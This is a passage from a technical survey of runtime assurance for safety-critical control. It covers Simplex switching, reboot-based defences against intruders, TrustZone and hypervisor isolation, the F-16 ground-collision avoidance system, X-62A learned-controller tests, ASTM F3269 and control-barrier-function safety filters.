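Abdi and colleagues did not rely on detection at all. Their 2017 design assumes that an intruder may take full control as soon as the computer connects to the outside world. It then reboots the computer before even the worst possible commands could harm the plant. The plant's inertia makes this feasible. The design needs one ordinary processor and a simple external timer, and works as follows:

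1. The timer sends a signal to the processor's restart pin. The processor reboots and reloads all its software from read-only memory, which removes anything the intruder added.
2. The computer keeps all its external connections closed except those to the sensors and actuators. During this isolated interval, the fallback controls the plant while another program calculates how long the computer can safely run before the next reboot.
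3. The program sends this time to the timer, which accepts only one value after each reboot. An intruder who arrives later cannot postpone the restart.
4. The computer opens its connections and starts the main controller, which runs until the timer expires.

If the plant is so close to a limit that no restart time would be safe, the computer extends the isolated interval. The fallback moves the plant away from the limit until the program finds a safe restart time.

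The program accepts a restart time only if it meets three conditions. First, the plant must stay in the allowed set until the next reboot has finished, whatever commands the intruder sends. This period includes the reboot because the actuators keep executing the last command they received, which may be the intruder's. Second, from every state the plant could have reached by the end of the reboot, the fallback must be able to keep it in the allowed set for a further fixed period. Third, the plant must be in the recoverable set at the end of that period. The program checks these conditions with the real-time reachability algorithm developed for Simplex, but allows for every command the actuators can carry out.

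In the server hall with a four-minute cooling delay, the highest recoverable temperature is 30 °C. An intruder who turns off the cooling can warm the hall by half a degree a minute. If the hall is at 26 °C after a reboot, it could reach 30 °C in eight minutes. A reboot takes one minute, so the timer must expire within seven. At 29.5 °C, the hall could reach 30 °C in one minute, and the reboot would take up that minute. No restart time is safe, so the fallback has to cool the hall first.

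Abdi and colleagues calculated restart times for two plants. The longest safe interval was 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) for a simulated warehouse room whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C, and 1.23 seconds for a two-fan bench-top helicopter that had to avoid hitting the surface beneath it.

The difference determines how much useful work the main controller can do. Abdi and colleagues define availability as the share of time the main controller is running, rather than the computer being rebooted or isolated. They report 99.9 per cent for the warehouse and 64.3 per cent for the helicopter. Each figure is an average over many states of the plant, using weights they chose to reflect how often the plant would be in each. They assumed that the warehouse computer takes ten seconds to reboot. One such reboot every 6,235 seconds would by itself reduce availability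 to 99.8 per cent, so the reported 99.9 per cent is best treated as approximate.

The researchers then attacked a working controller connected to the real helicopter. In one test they stopped its main program, and in another they replaced the sensor readings inside the software. In the most severe test, the attack began immediately after each isolated interval and turned off the fans. The helicopter never hit the surface in any test, but in this one it made no progress along its path because the computer spent most of its time rebooting or recovering. For the warehouse test, they connected the same controller to a simulation. With an outside temperature of 45 °C, the attack turned on both heaters, and the computer rebooted before the room reached 30 °C.

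A reboot doesn't repair the weakness that let the intruder in. Abdi and colleagues therefore randomised the order in which the computer created and ran its tasks after each restart, to make it harder to repeat an attack. They also considered plants that move too fast for guaranteed restart times but could reboot on a fixed schedule. This can reduce the risk of damage, but it doesn't always. Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of causing damage in the first 20 seconds after any reboot. Over ten such periods, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

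1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

The reboots help if an uninterrupted attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success in the same 200 seconds. If its chance would be only 20 per cent, perhaps because an intruder who fails early rarely succeeds soon afterwards, the reboots increase the risk by letting the intruder start afresh each time.

None of the three conditions depends on the main controller, so read-only memory could work even with a learned controller that engineers retrain every day, as Luo and colleagues did with their cooling model. Engineers could keep only the trusted programs in read-only memory and download the latest network after the isolated interval. Even if an intruder tampered with the network during the download, the restart calculation would already have allowed for the worst commands.

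Jagtap and colleagues adapted the idea to crashes, in a design whose main controller can be a neural network. The computer restarts only after a fault. In every control cycle, a small trusted program checks that the fallback and the decision module have both run. If they have, it resets a hardware timer. Otherwise the timer expires and reboots the computer. The decision module accepts a command only if the plant would remain safe and recoverable with that command in force throughout a reboot. A slower reboot therefore leaves fewer acceptable states, and for some plants there may be none. The researchers tested the design by injecting faults into controllers for a pendulum and a bench-top helicopter. The design assumes that a fault may stop the fallback or the decision module from running but never changes what they compute, so it offers no guarantee against an intruder who rewrites them.

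### Protected areas within one processor

Many processors now include hardware that isolates a small protected area from the rest of the software. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses one version of this hardware, ARM's TrustZone, to check a controller without a second chip. TrustZone gives a processor a secure and a non-secure state, and code in the non-secure state cannot read or change memory reserved for the secure state. The paper appeared online in June 2025, but the manuscript dates from October 2022.

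The controller runs in the non-secure state. The secure state receives the sensor readings first and stores the correct setpoint and parameters. It then checks that the controller has answered on time and that the plant is responding as expected. For a well-designed linear control loop, engineers can calculate in advance how quickly the controlled quantity should settle at its setpoint. CyFence requires it to stay within

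setpoint ± e^(−ωξt),

where t is time, ω is the loop's natural frequency and ξ is its damping, which measures how quickly oscillations die out. The permitted band narrows as time passes. If the controlled quantity leaves it, CyFence starts a recovery procedure, such as switching to a second controller that no attacker can reach.

Longari and colleagues simulated attacks on anti-lock brakes, which limit how much a car's wheels skid. The attacks changed the controller's parameters, setpoint or output, and the check detected them after 0.18 to 0.88 seconds. A timing check could miss such attacks, since they need not change how long the program runs. In normal operation, the car took 62.9 metres to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second. An attack that raised the setpoint from 0.12 to 0.9 added 27.8 metres to that distance, but only one metre when CyFence switched to an unmodified controller.

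A more moderate attack, with a setpoint of 0.5, had a slightly larger effect. The car needed an extra 1.3 metres to stop even with CyFence, because the smaller deviation took longer to detect. An informed attacker might therefore choose a change that stays inside the band for as long as possible. Longari and colleagues reply that the brakes still work properly within the band. Their mildest attack, which added only 0.7 metres, is consistent with this.

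On a real circuit board, the checks added 27 microseconds to each 5-millisecond control cycle when the software looked up the bounds in a stored table. Recalculating the bounds each time took 502 microseconds, about a tenth of the cycle. The researchers call both overheads negligible, but a controller that already used most of its cycle might not have time for the recalculation.

Longari and colleagues also describe the architecture as suitable for most control algorithms. However, its formula relies on a linear loop with a known frequency and damping, which a neural controller does not generally provide, so engineers would need another way to decide how the plant should respond. The division between the two states would still be useful. Longari and colleagues specifically advise against putting a machine-learned controller in the secure state, where the code should be simple enough to verify.

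In a paper published in its final form in March 2026, Nesti and colleagues give the trusted software its own virtual machine. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divides one chip's cores, memory and devices between two virtual machines. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the other runs the fallback and the decision module. Only the second can access the sensors and motors needed for safety.

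In the pendulum experiment, the trusted machine ran a small real-time operating system on one core, and Linux ran on the other three. The decision module used an ellipsoid of recoverable states to decide when to switch to the fallback, as in classical Simplex. It also switched if the neural network's commands stopped arriving on time. The timing check mattered because the slowest response took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond deadline. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard enough to disrupt the neural controller, the fallback brought the pendulum back under control.

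The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee would require the decision module to predict the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and they believed the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. They saw no failure in extensive experiments, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

The second plant was a wheeled rover in a corridor. The trusted machine measured distances with a laser scanner, lowered the rover's speed limit as obstacles came closer, and stopped it if they came too close. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the trusted machine ordered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the neural network's speed commands through its internet connection. The speed limits took effect near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

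That attack tested the speed limits more than the isolation, since nobody tried to break out of the Linux machine or compromise the hypervisor. Nesti and colleagues say it may not count as a proper cyberattack. Three of them hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. The rover's trusted machine was also much more complex than the simple core Sha had recommended. It ran a reduced version of Linux and a large robotics package, which the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

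### What remains to be trusted

All these designs rely on correct sensor readings and on actuators that carry out the commands they receive. The table lists what else each design relies on.

| Design | Where the fallback and decision module run | What the design must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Early Simplex | On the same processor and operating system as the complex controller | The operating system, the drivers and any other program that could disrupt them |
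| System-Level Simplex (2009) | On a separate chip | The chip, its configuration and its position between the computer and the plant |
| S3A (2012) | On a separate chip that also times the controller | The same, plus a stable running time that an intruder cannot imitate, for early detection |
| Scheduled reboots (2017) | On the main processor, with the fallback in charge during an isolated interval after each reboot | The read-only software, the external timer, the closed connections and the model of the plant's worst behaviour |
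| Reboots after a fault (2018) | On the main processor | The timer, trusted code that faults can silence but not alter, and a fault-free period after each reboot |
| CyFence (2025) | Checks and recovery logic in the processor's secure state | The processor's isolation, the secure code and the network that carries the sensor readings |
| Hypervisor (2026) | In a separate virtual machine on the same chip | The hypervisor, the chip and the trusted machine's own operating system |

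Designers can also combine separate hardware with reboots. Jagtap and colleagues describe an earlier system in which the fallback had its own hardware and only the complex controller's side rebooted. The fallback could keep adjusting its commands during the reboot, so the plant did not have to stay safe under the last command sent before it. This makes reboots practical for faster plants, but brings back the cost of a second piece of hardware.

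## 2014 to 2026: automatic recovery in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, is the best-documented safety envelope in everyday use. The controller it overrides is a human pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

Pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out under high acceleration, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on something else. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic recovery system of that name. In a near miss over Arizona in May 2016, described by Hobbs and colleagues, a student passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below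 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Switching by simulated recovery

The fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, the computer simulates this manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path no longer clears the terrain. The system then starts the manoeuvre and ends it as soon as the aircraft is clear.

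Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll level, that uses up 100 metres. An aircraft with speed v and dive angle γ that pulls up at n g then loses a further

(v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. This assumes that the speed stays constant and the pull reaches full strength at once. At 5 g the loss is 134 metres, so the last moment at which the recovery still works comes at a height of 234 metres. In a 60-degree dive it comes at about 650 metres.

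An aircraft's recoverable set depends on its speed, dive angle, bank angle and the shape of the ground ahead. Computing the whole set in advance would require a separate computation for every valley the aircraft might enter. The simulation only checks whether the current state is recoverable, so new terrain requires new map data but no new proof. The example recovery also takes less than four seconds, which leaves little time for prediction errors to grow.

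Auto GCAS predicts a single path rather than the region of possible states that the method of Bak and colleagues uses, and it relies on the buffer to allow for errors in the aircraft model, position and map. Predicting one path takes less computing, but it protects the aircraft only if the buffer is wide enough.

The designers chose a fixed escape manoeuvre instead of having the computer work out the best one for each situation, partly because they could verify it beforehand and partly because pilots already knew it from training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for such systems, which is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then use it.

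### Why the system waits

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would keep interrupting them. In a study of the system's adoption, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Avoiding false alarms was therefore a safety measure too, since pilots who turned the system off would lose its protection.

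To define "needless", researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 150 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act between 384 and 234 metres.

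Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode for very low flying that has smaller buffers and so gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off.

### The record in service

The count of rescues has risen slowly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, from about 2016, reports four pilots saved. Defence Blog reproduces a Lockheed Martin count, dated 14 May 2020, of 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raises this to 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The highest count, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, is on an undated Lockheed Martin page. Some of that page's text is from about 2019, but the count must be later than July 2020. Air Education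 and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, a photo report from May 2026, describes continuing upgrades but gives no total.

These totals leave out needless interventions and any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL estimates that the system could prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. In about 2016, the squadron that tested it was still working on fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

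Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its terrain map, and it does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. AFRL attributes about 24 per cent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. In 2017 it successfully flight-tested a system designed to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions, but aircraft in service had no suitable data link for sharing their positions.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is not always appropriate. The requirements for Auto GCAS include several situations in which it must not act, because the fallback may be more dangerous than the controller it would replace. It must not act during a landing, when the aircraft approaches the ground on purpose, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre could damage both aircraft. It must also stay off when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, because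 pulling up could make the aircraft uncontrollable. Nor may it start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A failed navigation sensor, for example, could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### From an unconscious pilot to a neural network

As in other Simplex designs, the simulated recovery does not depend on who is flying. The system saved the aircraft even though the student was unconscious and provided no useful control. The service record is therefore good evidence that the switching rule works on a full-sized aircraft, with real sensors and terrain, whatever the reason for the dive.

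The record of automatic recovery with human pilots is much weaker evidence about how the rule would perform with a neural network in control, because pilots so rarely need it. A network trained to fly low might reach the boundary on every flight. If each recovery has a 98 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, a controller that needs 100 recoveries has an 87 per cent chance of at least one crash.

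Returning control to a learned controller also differs from returning it to a pilot. In 2016, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the system had. A network that dived because of a flaw in its training could well dive again in similar conditions. The 1.5-second limit came from human pilots' sense of danger, so designers would need another way to decide which interventions are unnecessary. An aircraft without a pilot also has nobody on board to interrupt a false alarm.

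### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA began testing learned controllers in flight in late 2022, using the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Several organisations supplied controllers, including the defence company Shield AI, which describes its use of reinforcement learning in *Autonomy for the World*.

The safeguards were much older than the controllers. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. This is a Simplex design with a fallback that is automatic at first and then human. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're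 going bad initially" before they improve. The safety pilots could also disconnect the controller themselves.

In 2023 the learned controllers flew simulated combat against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot would have had just over a second to react. Kohler also says the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This does not show how often the automatic trips acted, or what happened on the other flights. DARPA's programme manager, quoted in I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, said the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from simulation.

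A safety trip ends the test, so researchers also looked for a gentler mechanism. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Like Auto GCAS, their system, Guardrails, simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the present state. In this case it is a level 180-degree turn. The system takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, h, and uses it to mix the two commands:

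command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how sharply control shifts from the pilot to the fallback. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero, λ is one and the fallback has full control. If the pilot commands 4 g and the fallback commands 1 g when λ is 0.5, the aircraft receives a command of 2.5 g.

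Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. Singletary and colleagues report complete success. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but its acceleration exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited only the commanded acceleration, and the real aircraft overshot the command, which the simplified model did not predict. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. Faster blending towards the fallback could have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers chose to leave the pilot more control.

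A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a harder test than one who has passed out, but still does not cover everything a network might do. The closest published test with a network, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a detailed simulation of the X-62A and put a safety filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

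*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's flights had not yet tested learned controllers with real-world sensors or against uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the first gap in April 2026. An AI agent used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel programme that tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Neither account gives the number of interventions, so the intercepts are better evidence of what the agent could do than of how well its envelope worked. Humans could still override the AI in another series of tests, according to The Aviationist's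 *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

### What ASTM F3269 requires

A test programme can put a safety pilot in every aircraft, but an operator seeking certification for routine flights without one needs another way to show that the flights are safe. The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, its standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, in 2017. The current version is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). NASA traces the standard to its own research on drones with several safety monitors, which grew out of work on ground-collision avoidance.

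F3269 splits the decision module into a safety monitor, which selects the controller, and a switch, which activates it. The standard also adds an input manager to check incoming data, and its term for the fallbacks is "recovery functions". The pilot is the untrusted component in its ground-collision example.

Designers must build the trusted components to the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the learned controller would have needed the same level by itself. If the controller's failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the strictest standard. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that switching does not cause a harmful jolt.

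The most demanding requirement concerns coverage. For each fallback, designers determine the set of conditions in which they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, they determine where it can detect trouble. The system's coverage is

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where each F is the set for one fallback and each M the set for one monitor. A condition is covered only if at least one fallback and one monitor work there, and nobody may use the system outside this region. A server hall whose only fallback is full cooling, for example, leaves its coverage as soon as the chillers fail, even at a safe temperature.

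Designs with several fallbacks also need a rule for choosing between them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground but cross the boundary. A fallback designed for both limits might prevent both, at greater cost.

ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. Each project sets its own acceptable rate of false alarms.

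One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe two protections for it, a verified fallback and a pilot who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. On an uncrewed aircraft, a remote operator would have to fill the pilot's role, noticing the problem and responding in time over a working radio link.

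## 2014 to 2026: correcting each action instead of switching

A Simplex decision module can only pass on the learned controller's command or discard it. Suppose the server hall has reached its switching threshold and the learned controller proposes 45 per cent cooling, but 50 per cent would hold the temperature steady. The switch puts the hall on full cooling, although a small correction would have been enough. Hobbs and colleagues note that such jumps can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment, and that a car is unpleasant to ride in if it intervenes only by braking as hard as it can.

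A safety filter makes only a small correction to the controller's action instead of switching to another controller. The usual design uses a control barrier function and goes back to a 2014 conference paper on adaptive cruise control by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, cited in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026).

### A speed limit near the edge

The method applies to plants that obey an equation of the form

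ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) describes how the plant moves by itself and g(x) how strongly the command u acts on it. Doubling the command must double its effect, but the state x can enter the equation in any smooth way. This covers many plants that are not linear.

The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive at the states the plant may occupy and negative elsewhere, so that h measures the remaining safety margin. As the plant moves, the margin changes at the rate

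dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u),

where ∇h(x), the gradient, lists how strongly h responds to each state variable.

In principle the filter need only stop h from falling when it is exactly zero. Hobbs and colleagues explain why that rule is impractical: it applies only on the boundary, which has no thickness. The filter therefore enforces a condition everywhere inside the set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), where α is a positive constant.

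This condition allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge itself. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the actuators can deliver at least one command that meets the condition. Some versions replace αh with another increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

The fastest decline that the condition allows is dh/dt = −αh, whose solution is an exponential decay. Under any permitted commands, therefore,

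h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h(0) ≥ 0, the right-hand side never becomes negative. A plant that starts in the set where h ≥ 0 therefore stays there whatever the learned controller proposes, so the set is forward invariant.

### The closest permitted command

At each step, the filter takes the learned controller's command u_L and solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the actuators' limits.

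x has a known value at that moment, so the condition is linear in u. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. If u_L already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

With a single condition and no actuator limits, the filter doesn't even need a solver. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, derive the answer as a formula. If b = ∇h(x)g(x) is the effect of the command on h, and the proposed command misses the condition by an amount s, the corrected command is

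u = u_L + s bᵀ/‖b‖².

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines barrier functions with Lyapunov functions in the same program, so that it can also steer the plant towards a performance target without breaking the safety condition.

In the server hall without a cooling delay, let h = 32 − T. The temperature changes at 0.5 − u degrees a minute, so h changes at u − 0.5. With α = 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

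u ≥ 0.5 − 0.1(32 − T).

The hall needs at least 0.3 of full cooling at 30 °C and 0.5 at 32 °C. Below 27 °C the filter permits any command. If the learned controller proposes 0.2 at 31 °C, the filter raises it to 0.4. Even if the learned controller never proposes any cooling, the hall approaches its limit without reaching it. Starting from 27 °C, the margin shrinks from 5 degrees to 1.8 after ten minutes and to 0.7 after twenty.

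A larger α gives the learned controller more freedom but makes the eventual correction sharper. With α = 0.5, the filter does nothing until 31 °C. The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. If it acted only every five minutes, it could allow no cooling at 31 °C, and the hall would reach 33.5 °C before the next correction. With α = 0.1, the margin shrinks by at most half between corrections, so five-minute steps remain safe. In this hall, α multiplied by the time between corrections must not exceed 1.

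### When the cooling arrives late

A delay breaks the guarantee even if the filter acts continuously. Suppose chilled water takes four minutes to arrive, the hall is at 30 °C, and the cooling has been off for some time. No cooling can reach the hall during those four minutes, so it warms to 32 °C. Meanwhile the filter commands a cooling level of 0.3, rising to 0.5 only when the thermometer reads 32 °C. Each command takes effect four minutes later, when the hall is hotter and needs more cooling. The temperature peaks at 32.4 °C, although every command met the condition when the filter issued it.

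Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, explain that a command affects the plant only after the delay, and until then the plant follows commands sent earlier. The filter should therefore apply the condition to the state the plant will be in when the new command arrives. To predict that state, it stores the commands it has sent and simulates their effect over the delay. In the example, the filter immediately predicts 32 °C and commands 0.5. The hall warms to 32 °C and stays there.

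Molnar and colleagues simulated such a filter on a Segway that had to duck under a moving obstacle. The filter produced two different manoeuvres without instructions for either. Without a delay, the Segway leaned backwards and passed underneath, but with a delay it first reversed to make room and then leaned forwards.

The prediction's accuracy depends on the model and the estimated delay. If the water actually took five minutes, the hall in the example would reach 32.5 °C before any cooling arrived. Kiss and colleagues add a margin for such errors, and they concentrate it near the edge of the safe set so that it barely affects the learned controller elsewhere. The designer has to know a bound on the errors, and a more accurate prediction gives a stronger guarantee. Kiss and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cruise control.

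### Finding a function the actuators can enforce

Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large set that the actuators can protect the key challenge of the method. The obvious choice of h often fails. For a car approaching a wall, it is the distance d. But distance changes at the rate −v, which doesn't contain the brake command, so the filter has nothing to correct. The braking formula gives a better function:

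h = 2ad − v²,

where a is the strongest possible deceleration. It is zero or positive exactly when the car can still stop. If the command u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ −a + αh/(2v).

With a = 10 m/s², α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, a car 50 metres from the wall must decelerate at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 20 metres, which is its stopping distance, it must brake fully. Full braking meets the condition whenever h is zero or positive, so the filter always has a permitted command available.

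Designers can also reuse an ellipsoid from a Simplex design. If the fallback makes V decrease inside the ellipsoid V < 1, then h = 1 − V is a control barrier function. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to industrial plants, starting from any convex set in which the actuators can keep the state. There, h depends on how far the set can shrink towards its centre before its boundary reaches the current state. One constant sets how early the filter acts, whereas earlier filters based on such sets typically intervened only at the boundary.

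An invalid h may go unnoticed until the program has no solution. In the overloaded hall, which heats at 1.2 degrees a minute, the condition would be u ≥ 1.2 − 0.1(32 − T). Above 30 °C, this requires more than full cooling, so the solver would find no permitted command. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for linear plants that show in advance where a permitted command exists. The tests also identify failures that no choice of constants can fix, such as the one in the overloaded hall. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller ready in case the program finds no solution.

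Conditions can also conflict with each other. Each condition permits the commands on one side of a line, or of a plane if there are more commands. Two such regions always overlap unless they face in exactly opposite directions, as when the temperature requires more cooling than the actuator can supply. Kiss and colleagues give a formula that checks whether any command remains in that case. Three conditions can conflict even if every pair is compatible. For example, two identical halls might share a chiller that can supply 0.9 units of cooling in total. At 32 °C each hall needs 0.5 units, which the chiller can supply to either hall but not to both.

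If a conflict is temporary, the designer can let the program violate the less important condition, with a penalty that keeps the violation small. This won't help the two halls, because together they produce more heat than the chiller removes. Their operators need a bigger chiller or fewer running computers.

### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the heating rate rises to 0.8 while the filter still assumes 0.5. If the learned controller keeps proposing no cooling, the filter provides only 0.5 at 32 °C, so the hall keeps warming until the cooling matches the heating at 35 °C. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a plant with disturbances stays inside a set somewhat larger than the intended one. In the hall, the overshoot is the error in the heating rate divided by α. Raising α to 0.5 would reduce the overshoot from 3 degrees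 to 0.6, but the filter would start correcting later.

A robust filter instead assumes the worst heating rate the designer considers possible. With a rate of 0.8, it would keep the hall at or below 32 °C, but it would require 0.6 of full cooling at 30 °C and begin to intervene at 24 °C. Several uncertain quantities need not make the program much harder to solve. Hobbs and colleagues show that the filter only has to check the corners if the possible values form a box or another convex shape with flat sides.

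Assuming the worst disturbance at every moment is too cautious if disturbances are large but brief. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead assumes a limit on their total effect. Its function measures the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure while the fallback controls the plant. For example, a hall at 30 °C on full cooling can exceed its temperature limit only if at least two degrees' worth of extra heat arrives. The theorems hold for the exact function. For complicated plants, a neural network approximates it and experiments test the result, including one in which a four-legged robot avoided a small drone.

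From 2020, researchers also designed filters that allow for false measurements.

### Planning a way back

A barrier condition considers only the next instant, so the designer has to build everything about the future into h beforehand. In Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter works out the future while the plant runs. It needs a model of the plant and a small terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. At each step, the filter searches for a short sequence of commands that

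- starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command,
- keeps the plant within its limits according to the model, and
- ends in the terminal set.

The filter applies only the first command of its plan, then plans again from the new state. If such a plan can start with the learned controller's command, the filter applies that command unchanged.

If the search fails at the next step, the filter searches for a plan one step shorter. Such a plan must exist if the model is exact, because the plant has just carried out the first command of a valid plan and the rest of that plan still leads to the terminal set. If the full-length search keeps failing, the filter keeps shortening the plan until the plant reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

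With an inexact model, the true path drifts away from the planned one, so the filter tightens the limits more for later steps of the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the plant then stays safe with a chosen probability, provided the model's errors are small enough. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that a learning program had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than five degrees past the top. They tightened the limits by 2 per cent one step ahead and by about 36 per cent nineteen steps ahead, amounts they chose by sampling simulations rather than by proof. Without the filter, the program broke the limits. With it, the program succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved.

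Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned that even small departures from the model can make a predictive filter fail. Their *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a second planning problem that always has a solution, because it allows constraint violations but penalises them. Its solutions bring the plant back to states where the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) develops predictive filters for plants whose model is itself a neural network.

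### Three filters built on a fallback

If a fallback controller already exists, the filter can simulate it instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that do this. All three require the fallback to bring the plant to a terminal set without breaking a limit, but they use the simulation differently.

A backup control barrier function simulates the fallback from the current state and uses the smallest safety margin along the resulting path as h. It also calculates how a small change in the current state would alter that path. A quadratic program then finds the command closest to the learned controller's that keeps the margins from shrinking too fast, and the fallback never has to take control.

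Model predictive shielding simulates the learned controller running for one update interval and the fallback running after it. If the whole simulated path is safe, the learned controller keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the fallback takes over. This is a Simplex switch based on a simulated recovery, much like the one in Auto GCAS.

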